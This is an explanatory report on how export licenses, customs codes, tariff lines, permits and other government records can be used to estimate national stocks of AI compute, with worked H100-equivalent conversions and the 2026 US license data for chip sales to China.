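# Government records as a source of data on AI compute

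## What AI compute is and which records governments hold on it

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips that companies build or use mainly to train and run AI models. The chips sit in servers, which are housed in data centers that draw electricity from a grid. The distribution of AI compute became a policy question in October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Governments rarely count AI chips directly.

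Governments hold a great deal of paperwork about AI servers and data centers. A server needs a customs declaration to cross a border, and a company that wants fifty megawatts for a new data center has to request the power from a utility or grid operator. Administrative records are data that a government holds because it licenses, taxes, inspects, permits or buys something, not because it set out to measure it. Whether anyone can use these records to count AI compute depends on what information each form requires and who has to file it.

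### Accelerators, servers and the H100-equivalent

An accelerator is a chip specialized for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are leading examples. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

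A server is a computer that holds processors, memory and storage, and an AI server often has eight accelerators. A cluster is a group of servers with connections fast enough for hundreds or thousands of accelerators to work on one calculation. A data center is the building where these servers run. Analysts use "hyperscale" only for sites with at least 5,000 servers and more than 100 megawatts of power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

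Chip counts are a misleading measure of AI compute because chips differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a model it had weakened to fit under US export limits for China. Together they had the computing power of about 21,000 H100s, the flagship chip Nvidia released in 2022, so counting each H20 as an H100 would overstate their computing power almost sevenfold.

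The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any accelerator's performance as a multiple of one H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. "8-bit" is the number format, and "dense" means that the chip performs every operation, without skipping zeros to gain speed.

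Nvidia's older A100 makes a good example. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and the H100, in its main server version, at 1,979 trillion. So:

624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.3153 H100e per A100

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 226,324 A100s in the second quarter of 2022. Multiplying by 0.3153 gives about 71,360 H100e, close to the 71,362 in Epoch AI's table. The result is less precise than it looks because the sales estimate has a 90% range of about 173,000 to 294,000 chips. The conversion is more certain than the sales estimate.

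US export rules use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the number format. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the same figure in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

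H100e is based on a chip's peak speed on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (roughly, running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some makers also publish incomplete specifications. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for its Ascend 910C, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assume about twice the 16-bit rating, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. That makes a 910C worth 0.76 to 0.81 of an H100. H100e is adequate for measuring how much hardware a country has, but it is a poor guide to how many users or AI agents that hardware can serve.

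### Stock and flow

The stock of AI compute is the capacity in place at a given date. A flow is the capacity that arrives, leaves or goes out of service over a period. One identity ties them together:

stock now = stock before + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

Every term in the equation has to be in the same unit and cover the same territory. For most countries, domestic production is close to zero because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, mostly in Taiwan. Most of these countries' new compute therefore comes from imports. Retirements are the term people most often leave out. Epoch AI does not deduct them from its totals, arguing that AI hardware lasts several years and that older chips are a small share of a fast-growing total. That is reasonable for now but will become less so if growth slows.

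The identity can be hard to fill in, as it is for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production, and the chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI models need for training and use, and arrived at nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude.

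Smuggled chips are imported without a truthful record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through the end of 2025. The width of that range is about half of ChinaTalk's total.

Remote access raises a different problem, because the chips never enter China. If a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the identity counts it in Malaysia's stock. It belongs in China's stock only if chips are counted by who uses them. ChinaTalk put such rentals at more than a third of China's compute in April 2026 and, with a new model, at about a fifth in November. An American firm may own the Malaysian server, so adding up national totals that mix location, ownership and use will count some chips twice.

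### The path of one chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a government that wants to locate AI compute should track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. Chips are easier to track because they pass through a narrow supply chain. The paper is about arms-control-style verification, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary government records.

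An Nvidia accelerator bound for a data center in Virginia starts in Taiwan, where TSMC fabricates the chip and packages it with high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The paperwork also starts at this stage. If a chip's designer is not on an approved list, US rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, and the factory or packaging firm has only limited ways to rebut the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm therefore has to check whom it is working for, and it keeps records of what it finds.

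The next step is server assembly, much of which now runs through Mexico. S&P Global (2026) found that Mexican imports of computer servers from Taiwan had reached $28.4 billion, in data running to mid-2026. In the first half of that year, Mexico supplied 34.5% of US server imports and Taiwan 36%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. A chip that goes from Taiwan through Mexico to the United States crosses two borders, and at each one the exporter and the importer file separate declarations. Adding up world trade in servers therefore counts the chip more than once.

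In Virginia, the server goes into a building that needed a construction permit and usually an air permit for its backup generators. The operator also had to request a grid connection, often years earlier. If the operator rents the server out by the hour, as cloud providers do, it keeps a record of who the customer is.

Shipping abroad creates another record. If the buyer had been a Malaysian company, the exporter would have needed a BIS license, because the November 2026 rule extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The exporter should also obtain and keep records of the foreign data center's checks on its own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center cannot or will not supply that information,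 that is a red flag the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Due-diligence files on the chip's designer | Factory or packaging firm; BIS can ask for them | To establish whether US export rules restrict the chip |
| Server assembly | Customs declarations for chips and parts coming in and servers going out | Customs authority of each country | Duties, border control, trade statistics |
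| Export to a restricted destination | License application; reports on exempt shipments | BIS | To decide which buyers may receive the chips |
| Entry into the United States | Import declaration with product code, value and origin | US customs; the Census Bureau publishes totals | Duties and trade statistics |
| Data center construction | Building permit, air permit, local tax file | Local and state offices | Safety, air quality, revenue |
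| Power connection | Connection request with location and megawatts | Utility or grid operator | To plan lines and substations |
| Operation | Energy report, where the law requires one | Energy ministry, regulator or statistical agency | Efficiency policy and energy statistics |
| Cloud rental | Know-your-customer (KYC) file | Cloud provider; in some cases also the chip exporter | To screen customers |
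| Purchase by a public body | Contract and award notice | Purchasing agency | Control of public spending |

Private companies, rather than governments, hold several of these files. A cloud provider's customer file becomes an administrative record only when an authority demands it, and a private utility may hold connection requests that its regulator never sees in full. None of the records in the table track when chips are retired. An operator may remove a scrapped server from a tax schedule, and will file an export declaration if it sells one abroad, but no office has a reason to record when a chip stops working.

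### Surveys and private estimates

In a statistical survey, an agency decides what it wants to know, writes questions, and usually promises to use the answers only for statistics. The main difficulty is getting replies. When the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistical agency for energy, ran a pilot survey of data centers' energy use, it approached 50 facilities and received 9 responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Administrative records largely avoid this problem because a company that wants a license or a grid connection has to fill in the form. But the form covers only what the office needs, which for a grid planner is megawatts, not the number of GPUs.

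Private estimates of AI compute draw on company accounts, supply-chain data, satellite images or press reports. Most published figures are private estimates, including some that officials use. For example, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used data from Epoch AI to chart the growth of AI computing clusters. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two.

The categories overlap, since private estimates can be made from administrative records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a tool, launched in October 2026, that uses customs records to work out where chips end up. By its count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Official figures are not always better than private ones. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips,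 while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. You et al. suspect that the official figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, without imported parts, in which case the two figures count different sets of chips.

### Five tests for a record

How useful a record is for counting AI compute depends on its coverage, its timeliness, whether it distinguishes AI chips from other equipment, whether it can be linked with other records, and who may see it.

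Coverage is the share of chips, owners or places that a record includes. Thresholds and exemptions reduce it, and so does importing chips inside other products, such as accelerators already mounted in servers. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) that chip trade figures miss around $50 billion of US net chip imports because the chips arrive inside other products. According to ChinaTalk, the November 2026 rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese firm that rents compute in Virginia does not need a license under it.

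Customs data are weakest at distinguishing AI chips from other equipment. The six-digit code for a server does not separate a machine with eight H100s from one that hosts web pages. Countries also apply the codes differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan reported roughly $13 billion of trade with each other under three codes that cover servers, graphics cards and parts. Federal Reserve staff found that the US put most of it under one code, while Taiwan put more under the other two. The working paper *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to decide which of the finer US codes belonged to AI infrastructure. Electricity records have a similar problem, since a megawatt can power any kind of computer.

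Timeliness matters more for data on AI compute than for most economic statistics. The compute that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 60% of all compute ever added dates from the last twelve months (1 − 1/2.5), so even a complete register would miss more than half the stock if it were a year out of date. Records can also come too early. A grid connection request may come years before the first server, and some requests never lead to a building.

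Linking records means finding the same chip, buyer or site in different files. Customs data have codes and values, permits have addresses, and KYC files have company names. Without a common identifier, an analyst has to match names, which differ when a developer builds through a subsidiary. Governments can avoid this problem by collecting the data together. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If that happens, one filing would combine two records that are separate almost everywhere else.

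The last property is access, which is often worse for records that do well on the others. License applications describe chips, buyers and destinations in detail, but confidentiality law keeps them largely out of public view. ChinaTalk, after estimating China's compute by hand, hoped that the US government secretly maintains a credible figure. Customs agencies publish totals but remove company names first. Local building permits are often available on request but contain little or no information about chips.

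## Export licenses for AI chips

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published part of the confidential license data, in tables of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell accelerators to China. The tables list approvals for almost 880,000 chips. Far fewer seem to have reached Chinese data centers, and most of the world's trade in AI chips never needed a license.

### Which chips need a license

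US export rules classify sensitive goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced accelerators fall under ECCN 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. The license requirement therefore still applies after a chip is installed in a server, but the chip's customs code does not.

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), for which the rules give this formula:

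TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. If a chip works in several number formats, the highest result counts.

In 2023 BIS added a second measure, so that chipmakers could not escape the rule by selling many small processors in place of one large one:

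performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The H100 falls in this category, with a TPP of about 15,800, an area of 814 square millimeters, and a density of about 19.4. A second category, 3A090.b, covers weaker data center chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

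Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid all of these limits. Its 8-bit rating of 296 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia could sell it to China without a license for a year and a half, until the US government told the company by letter in April 2025 that the H20 needed one. An analyst who knew only the published thresholds would wrongly conclude that the chip still didn't need a license after that.

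Whether an export needs a license depends on the destination and the buyer's owner as well as the chip. Until November 2026, an H100 needed a license if it was going to China or certain other countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. An H100 going to Malaysia or Singapore needed one only if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

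### The January 2026 rule for the H200

BIS used to presume that it would refuse any application to export a 3A090.a chip to China. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as fairly narrowly tailored to the H200 and MI325X.

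The easier review covers only exports from the United States, not reexports, exports from abroad or transfers within China (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian et al., 2026, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each chip into the United States first and pay a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An independent US laboratory then tests the chips before they leave the country.

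Because of this detour, an H200 for Alibaba now has a US import declaration, a test report, a license and a US export declaration, whereas a direct sale from Taiwan would have had no US customs record. The chip also enters US import statistics without adding to the US stock, so anyone who estimates American AI compute from imports has to subtract such chips when they are exported.

### What an application contains

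The standard application form asks for the names and addresses of the applicant, the purchaser, any intermediary, the company that will receive the goods and the company that will use them. It also asks for the ECCN, model, quantity, unit price, total value, technical description and intended use. BIS adds its decision and any conditions. Congress has asked for similar information. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*, Representative Michael McCaul requested the name of each applicant and its parent company, a description of the item with its ECCN, and the name of the end user.

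For the H200 and similar chips, BIS also requires the applicant to give the total number of units of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff. BIS asks for this total because it caps exports to China and Macau. Finnegan puts the cap at 50% of the units a company ships to US customers. No other record covered so far contains a manufacturer's own count of US deliveries by model. For a government that wanted to measure its country's compute, these supporting papers might be more useful than the licenses.

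License data depends on what the applicant writes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to help with sales to Chinese companies. An end user's address is also a weak guide to where a chip will run, since a company like Alibaba has many data centers, including some outside China.

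### The committee's release

Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, released the tables under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind US export licensing. The law protects such data but lets Congress obtain them. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, reports that the committee received the information directly from the administration. This route already existed in 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* that it honors requests for protected data from the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction.

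Earlier releases were much coarser. One covered applications from 2018 to 2023 that involved Chinese companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that suppliers may not ship to without a license. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that of the 3,934 applications, BIS approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion. That is an approval rate of 67% by number and 38% by value. These figures can't be converted into compute because the dollar values cover every kind of product.

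The 2026 tables list chips and buyers for December 2025 to May 2026. They show requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for 879,868, about a quarter of the total, according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Eastland and Ford found that Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of roughly 950,000 chips, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got approval for all the chips they had requested. The requests are a poor measure of demand, because buyers who expect approval for only part of their request have a reason to ask for more, and two suppliers may apply to fill the same need.

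The approvals that Mathur and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) itemize are these:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
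| **Sum of these** | **296,780** | **300,000** |

Other buyers account for the remaining 283,088. The table doesn't show that some approvals are under other company names. AMD's approval for Tencent is under the name of a subsidiary, Oriental Power Holdings, and its approval for ByteDance is under Beijing Zitiao Network Technology. A search of the files for "Tencent" would find only half of Tencent's chips.

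The number 75,000 appears so often that it looks like a limit. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* treated it as a limit per buyer and multiplied it by ten approved buyers to get a maximum of about 750,000 chips. But the limit seems to have applied to each supplier's sales to a buyer, since the tables list ByteDance and Tencent each with approvals totaling 150,000 chips from two suppliers.

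Eastland and Ford note that the released document does not specify the chip models. If the Nvidia chips are H200s and the AMD chips are MI325Xs, the approvals can still be turned into H100-equivalents. The H200 has the same 8-bit rating as the H100, so it counts as 1. The MI325X has a rating of about 2,610 trillion operations per second, which makes it worth 1.32. The result depends on who makes the 283,088 chips without a known supplier:

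all Nvidia: 579,868 + (300,000 × 1.32) ≈ 976,000 H100e

all AMD: 296,780 + (583,088 × 1.32) ≈ 1,066,000 H100e

Either way, the approvals come to about a million H100e, more than a third of the 2.8 million ChinaTalk estimated for China's total compute. Mistaking the approvals for deliveries would have changed that estimate substantially.

### From approval to delivery

The tables are dated May 11, 2026, and BIS had marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes. The committee published the tables six months later. Until then, the best official evidence was testimony. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China and that the number shipped was "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. He also said that his department had given Congress a confidential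 list of H200 applications and their status. His testimony is consistent with the tables because the approvals are permissions to ship, while he was describing actual shipments.

A license normally lasts four years and does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver any of the approved chips. The 50% cap can also keep deliveries below the approved quantity. For example, AMD could send 300,000 MI325Xs to China only if it sent at least 600,000 to American customers.

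China's government also decides whether the chips can enter the country. It began admitting H200s case by case in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, while the committee's tables give 75,000 and 150,000. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report in The Information, a technology publication, that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

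Two later figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That would be 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, though some of the money may be for other products, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. But two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's permission.

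If those 600,000 chips had brought in the whole $2.4 billion, Nvidia would have charged $4,000 each, which is not believable. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s sold on China's unofficial market for more than $900,000 in late October, about three times the price a year before. Even the older price comes to more than $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Sales in the previous quarter were too small to account for the difference. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stockpile as revenue, or the sources overstated it. The stockpile is also slightly larger than the 579,868 chips that Nvidia could have had approved by May 11 if every chip without a known supplier were its own. Later approvals might explain the excess, since Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE was among the latest to get one.

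Far fewer chips appear to have reached Chinese data centers through licensed channels. One person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

The Hong Kong chips matter for estimates based on official records because US rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China for licensing purposes since 2020. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse therefore counts as a completed export to China, even though it is not in use. The number of chips approved for export is an upper limit, the number exported is lower, and the number installed may be lower still.

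The government could narrow the first of these gaps. Exporters have to cite the license number in their export declarations, so an official with access to both license and declaration records can work out how much of each license the holder has used. The "not shipped" label in the committee's tables implies that someone at BIS was keeping track. If the government published a monthly total of used licenses, outsiders would learn more than they do from the approvals, and the total would not have to identify any buyer.

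### Sales that leave no license record

A license record exists only if an exporter had to apply for a license. Most AI compute has no such record, because most of it goes to data centers in the United States and so is not exported, and servers sent to Germany or Japan have generally not needed a license.

The gap is also large for China, where the rules are strictest. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA. The card is a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. If its TPP is below 4,800, each card equals at most 0.30 of an H100, and 3 million of them would amount to at most 900,000 H100e. That upper bound is close to the total BIS approved for Chinese buyers by May. The true figure may be much lower, and an order, like a license, does not guarantee delivery,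 but license files would not show these cards in any case.

License records can also miss chips when it is unclear what the rules require. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies may have spent 18 months buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licenses, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap in the rules. The guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let legitimate data center operators keep using such chips for the time being. Kessler told Congress that companies without a license for their chips should disclose the violation themselves. These disclosures would give BIS a partial record years late, and the license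 files would contain no record of chips that companies did not disclose.

A policy change can also reduce the number of license records. A few days before the July hearing, the administration loosened export controls on the United Arab Emirates, which made it easier to send Nvidia chips there. A later drop in license applications for the Emirates would therefore not show that fewer chips are arriving. The records also omit smuggled chips.

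### What the November 2026 rule adds

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 fills part of this gap by extending the license requirement to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. BIS will therefore see, for the first time, most of the AI chips going to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have rented or placed a great deal of computing power.

Some information about the region was available earlier because Chinese-owned buyers there already needed licenses. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that BIS refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and the claim needs confirmation. If it is right, even refused applications show where a company planned to build and at what scale.

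The new rule also requires foreign manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC to get a US license to make advanced chips for a Chinese company, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Previously, a manufacturer could use its own screening to decide whether it needed a license. The newspaper cites a Financial Times report that both companies halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licenses. Chips that Chinese firms design and foreign factories make have been among the hardest to count, and US records will now list the quantity and customer for some of them.

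License totals from before and after November 19 are not comparable. If the number of licensed chips jumps in 2027, much of the increase will come from shipments to Malaysia or Singapore that would not have needed a license a year earlier. A consistent time series would have to exclude the five new countries or start again from that date.

### Reports and inspections after the license

BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the chips or a requirement to report on deliveries. It can also approve a data center instead of a shipment. Under a program BIS opened in September 2024, a foreign operator that passes a security review can become a "validated end user", and suppliers may then send it accelerators without a separate license for each shipment. The operator has to report to BIS and accept on-site reviews.

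Such reports could be a better measure than licenses because they describe chips that have arrived. But a large approved site generates few individual licenses, so its growth would look like a decline in a count of applications. The same problem applies to exempt shipments reported under the November rule. An estimate for Malaysia would need to combine the licenses and the reports without counting any shipment twice.

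End-use checks are the main way to verify the information in a license file. Before BIS decides on an application, an officer may visit the buyer to confirm that it exists and does the kind of work it claims. After delivery, an officer may visit to check that the chips are where they should be. Visits in China need the commerce ministry's cooperation. A check gives good evidence about one site on one day, and officers can reach only a small share of sites. At the July hearing, according to Legis1, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and asked Congress for a $215 million budget increase.

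If BIS chose inspection sites at random, even a modest number of visits would support an estimate of how many licensed chips are missing. But inspectors have good reason to visit suspicious buyers first, and the failure rate among those buyers would overstate the rate among others.

### Permits in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

Other governments along a chip's route also issue export permits. Taiwan requires them for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and can require one because of who the customer is. In June 2025 it added 601 organizations to its list of restricted customers, including Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to sell to either. Nearly every leading accelerator starts in Taiwan, so its permit records could in principle include sales that never pass through the United States. But a direct sale to an unlisted cloud company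 in a friendly country may leave only a customs declaration in Taiwan's records.

Singapore's permit system covers exports and some goods that only pass through its port. Its list of controlled goods follows agreements among many countries, which do not include the US thresholds for AI chips. The government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it expects companies in Singapore to take them into account. Its permit data may therefore omit a shipment that BIS would consider highly sensitive.

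In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The permit requirement doesn't apply to chips that arrive to stay, which are covered by American licenses under the November rule. A researcher with access to both sets of records could calculate the change in Malaysia's stock, excluding smuggled chips, by subtracting recorded departures from recorded arrivals. The calculation would need to include exempt shipments to US-owned data centers, and both governments would have to describe the same chips in the same way.

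## Estimating chip imports from customs codes

Customs records cover the US-bound chips that license files miss, because an importer had to declare nearly every accelerator now in the country. US goods imports reached a record $365.3 billion in October 2026, and imports of capital goods were 80% higher than a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *US Trade Deficit Gap Swells 10.7%* (2026). But capital goods also include aircraft and machine tools, and converting any of these dollar figures into a chip count takes several uncertain steps.

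### From an import entry to a monthly statistic

An importer or its broker files an entry with U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The entry lists the product's ten-digit code, country of origin, port, declared value and quantity, according to AI Analytics' *Census Foreign Trade Statistics*. It has no standard field for the chip's model or speed. Performance figures come from the manufacturer's specifications, not the invoice, according to *Section 232 semiconductors end use exclusions* by the customs broker Joffroy.

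The first six digits of the code come from the Harmonized System (HS), which nearly all trading countries share. The United States adds four more to make its import code, the HTS code. Exporters use a separate list, Schedule B, which matches the import list only through the sixth digit. Subtracting exports from imports therefore usually requires using the broader six-digit categories.

The Census Bureau adds up the entries from CBP by code, country and port, and publishes the totals every month. It releases an advance figure for all goods about 30 days after the month ends. Anyone can download the detailed tables for free, but the individual filings are confidential by law.

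The Census Bureau publishes two import totals. General imports count goods when they arrive, even if they go into a bonded warehouse or a foreign trade zone, where companies can store or process goods before they clear customs. Imports for consumption count goods when they clear. AI Analytics recommends the consumption figure for most purposes, but general imports show accelerators earlier if a server factory operates inside a zone. An analyst has to choose one total, because adding the two would count most goods twice.

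### Which codes contain AI hardware

An accelerator's code depends on how much of a computer surrounds it when it crosses the border.

| HS code | Scope | AI hardware | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged accelerators not yet on a board | Laptop and phone processors, microcontrollers |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator modules and boards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
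| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Gaming graphics cards, adapters |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Web servers, desktop computers without a screen or keyboard |

The extra digits in US customs codes are of limited help in isolating AI chips. *Global Demand for GPUs driven by Rapid Advancement of AI*, a report by the trade consultancy GTAIC, places GPUs mainly under 8473.30.1180, the catch-all for circuit boards other than memory modules. Complete servers usually enter under 8471.50.0150, another catch-all. Within 8542.31, even a line reserved for graphics processors would include gaming chips and leave out Google's TPUs.

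The customs code for chips themselves is a poor measure of AI chip imports because most accelerators arrive already mounted on boards or in servers. The United States imported only $39.0 billion of integrated circuits of all kinds in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026). It imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in just the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026), though growth between the two periods explains part of the difference. Information and communications equipment likewise accounted for more than 75% of the US trade deficit in advanced technology products in 2025, while the electronics group accounted for 3%, according to México, ¿cómo vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026).

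The parts code, 8473.30, can also mislead. US imports under it fell 5% in 2023, to $31.9 billion, even as demand for the H100 surged, then rose 73% in the first eight months of 2024. A slump in ordinary PC parts probably hid the growth in accelerator boards in 2023. Some of that growth is visible in the country data. GTAIC puts Taiwan's share of these imports at 29.5% in 2022 and 43.4% in 2023, so imports from Taiwan rose from about $9.9 billion to $13.8 billion while the total fell.

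### The chip tariff lines of 2026

The closest thing to a customs code for accelerators came from a tariff. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% duty on what the proclamation, published as Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), calls "a very narrow category of semiconductors". The duty covers goods in 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that contain a logic chip within one of two performance windows. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* defines them by TPP, the performance measure in the export rules, and memory bandwidth:

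- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 fits the first window and AMD's MI325X fits the second. *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232*, a summary by the customs broker GHY, names both chips. The H100 misses the first window because its memory is too slow, and the newer B200 is far above both windows.

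The tariff created nine special codes, 9903.79.01 to 9903.79.09, which importers report in addition to the ordinary code. The first is for chips that owe the duty. The second is for everything else in the three categories, so it covers B200 servers as well as web servers and laptop motherboards. The other seven are for exempt uses. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes the design as a surgical way to hit AI accelerators without catching laptops. The design works for charging the duty but not for counting AI chips, because it singles out only two models. Hsiao says the data center exemption let the $143.2 billion of processing units in almost free of the duty. Much of that equipment probably didn't need the exemption, because B200 servers fall outside the windows.

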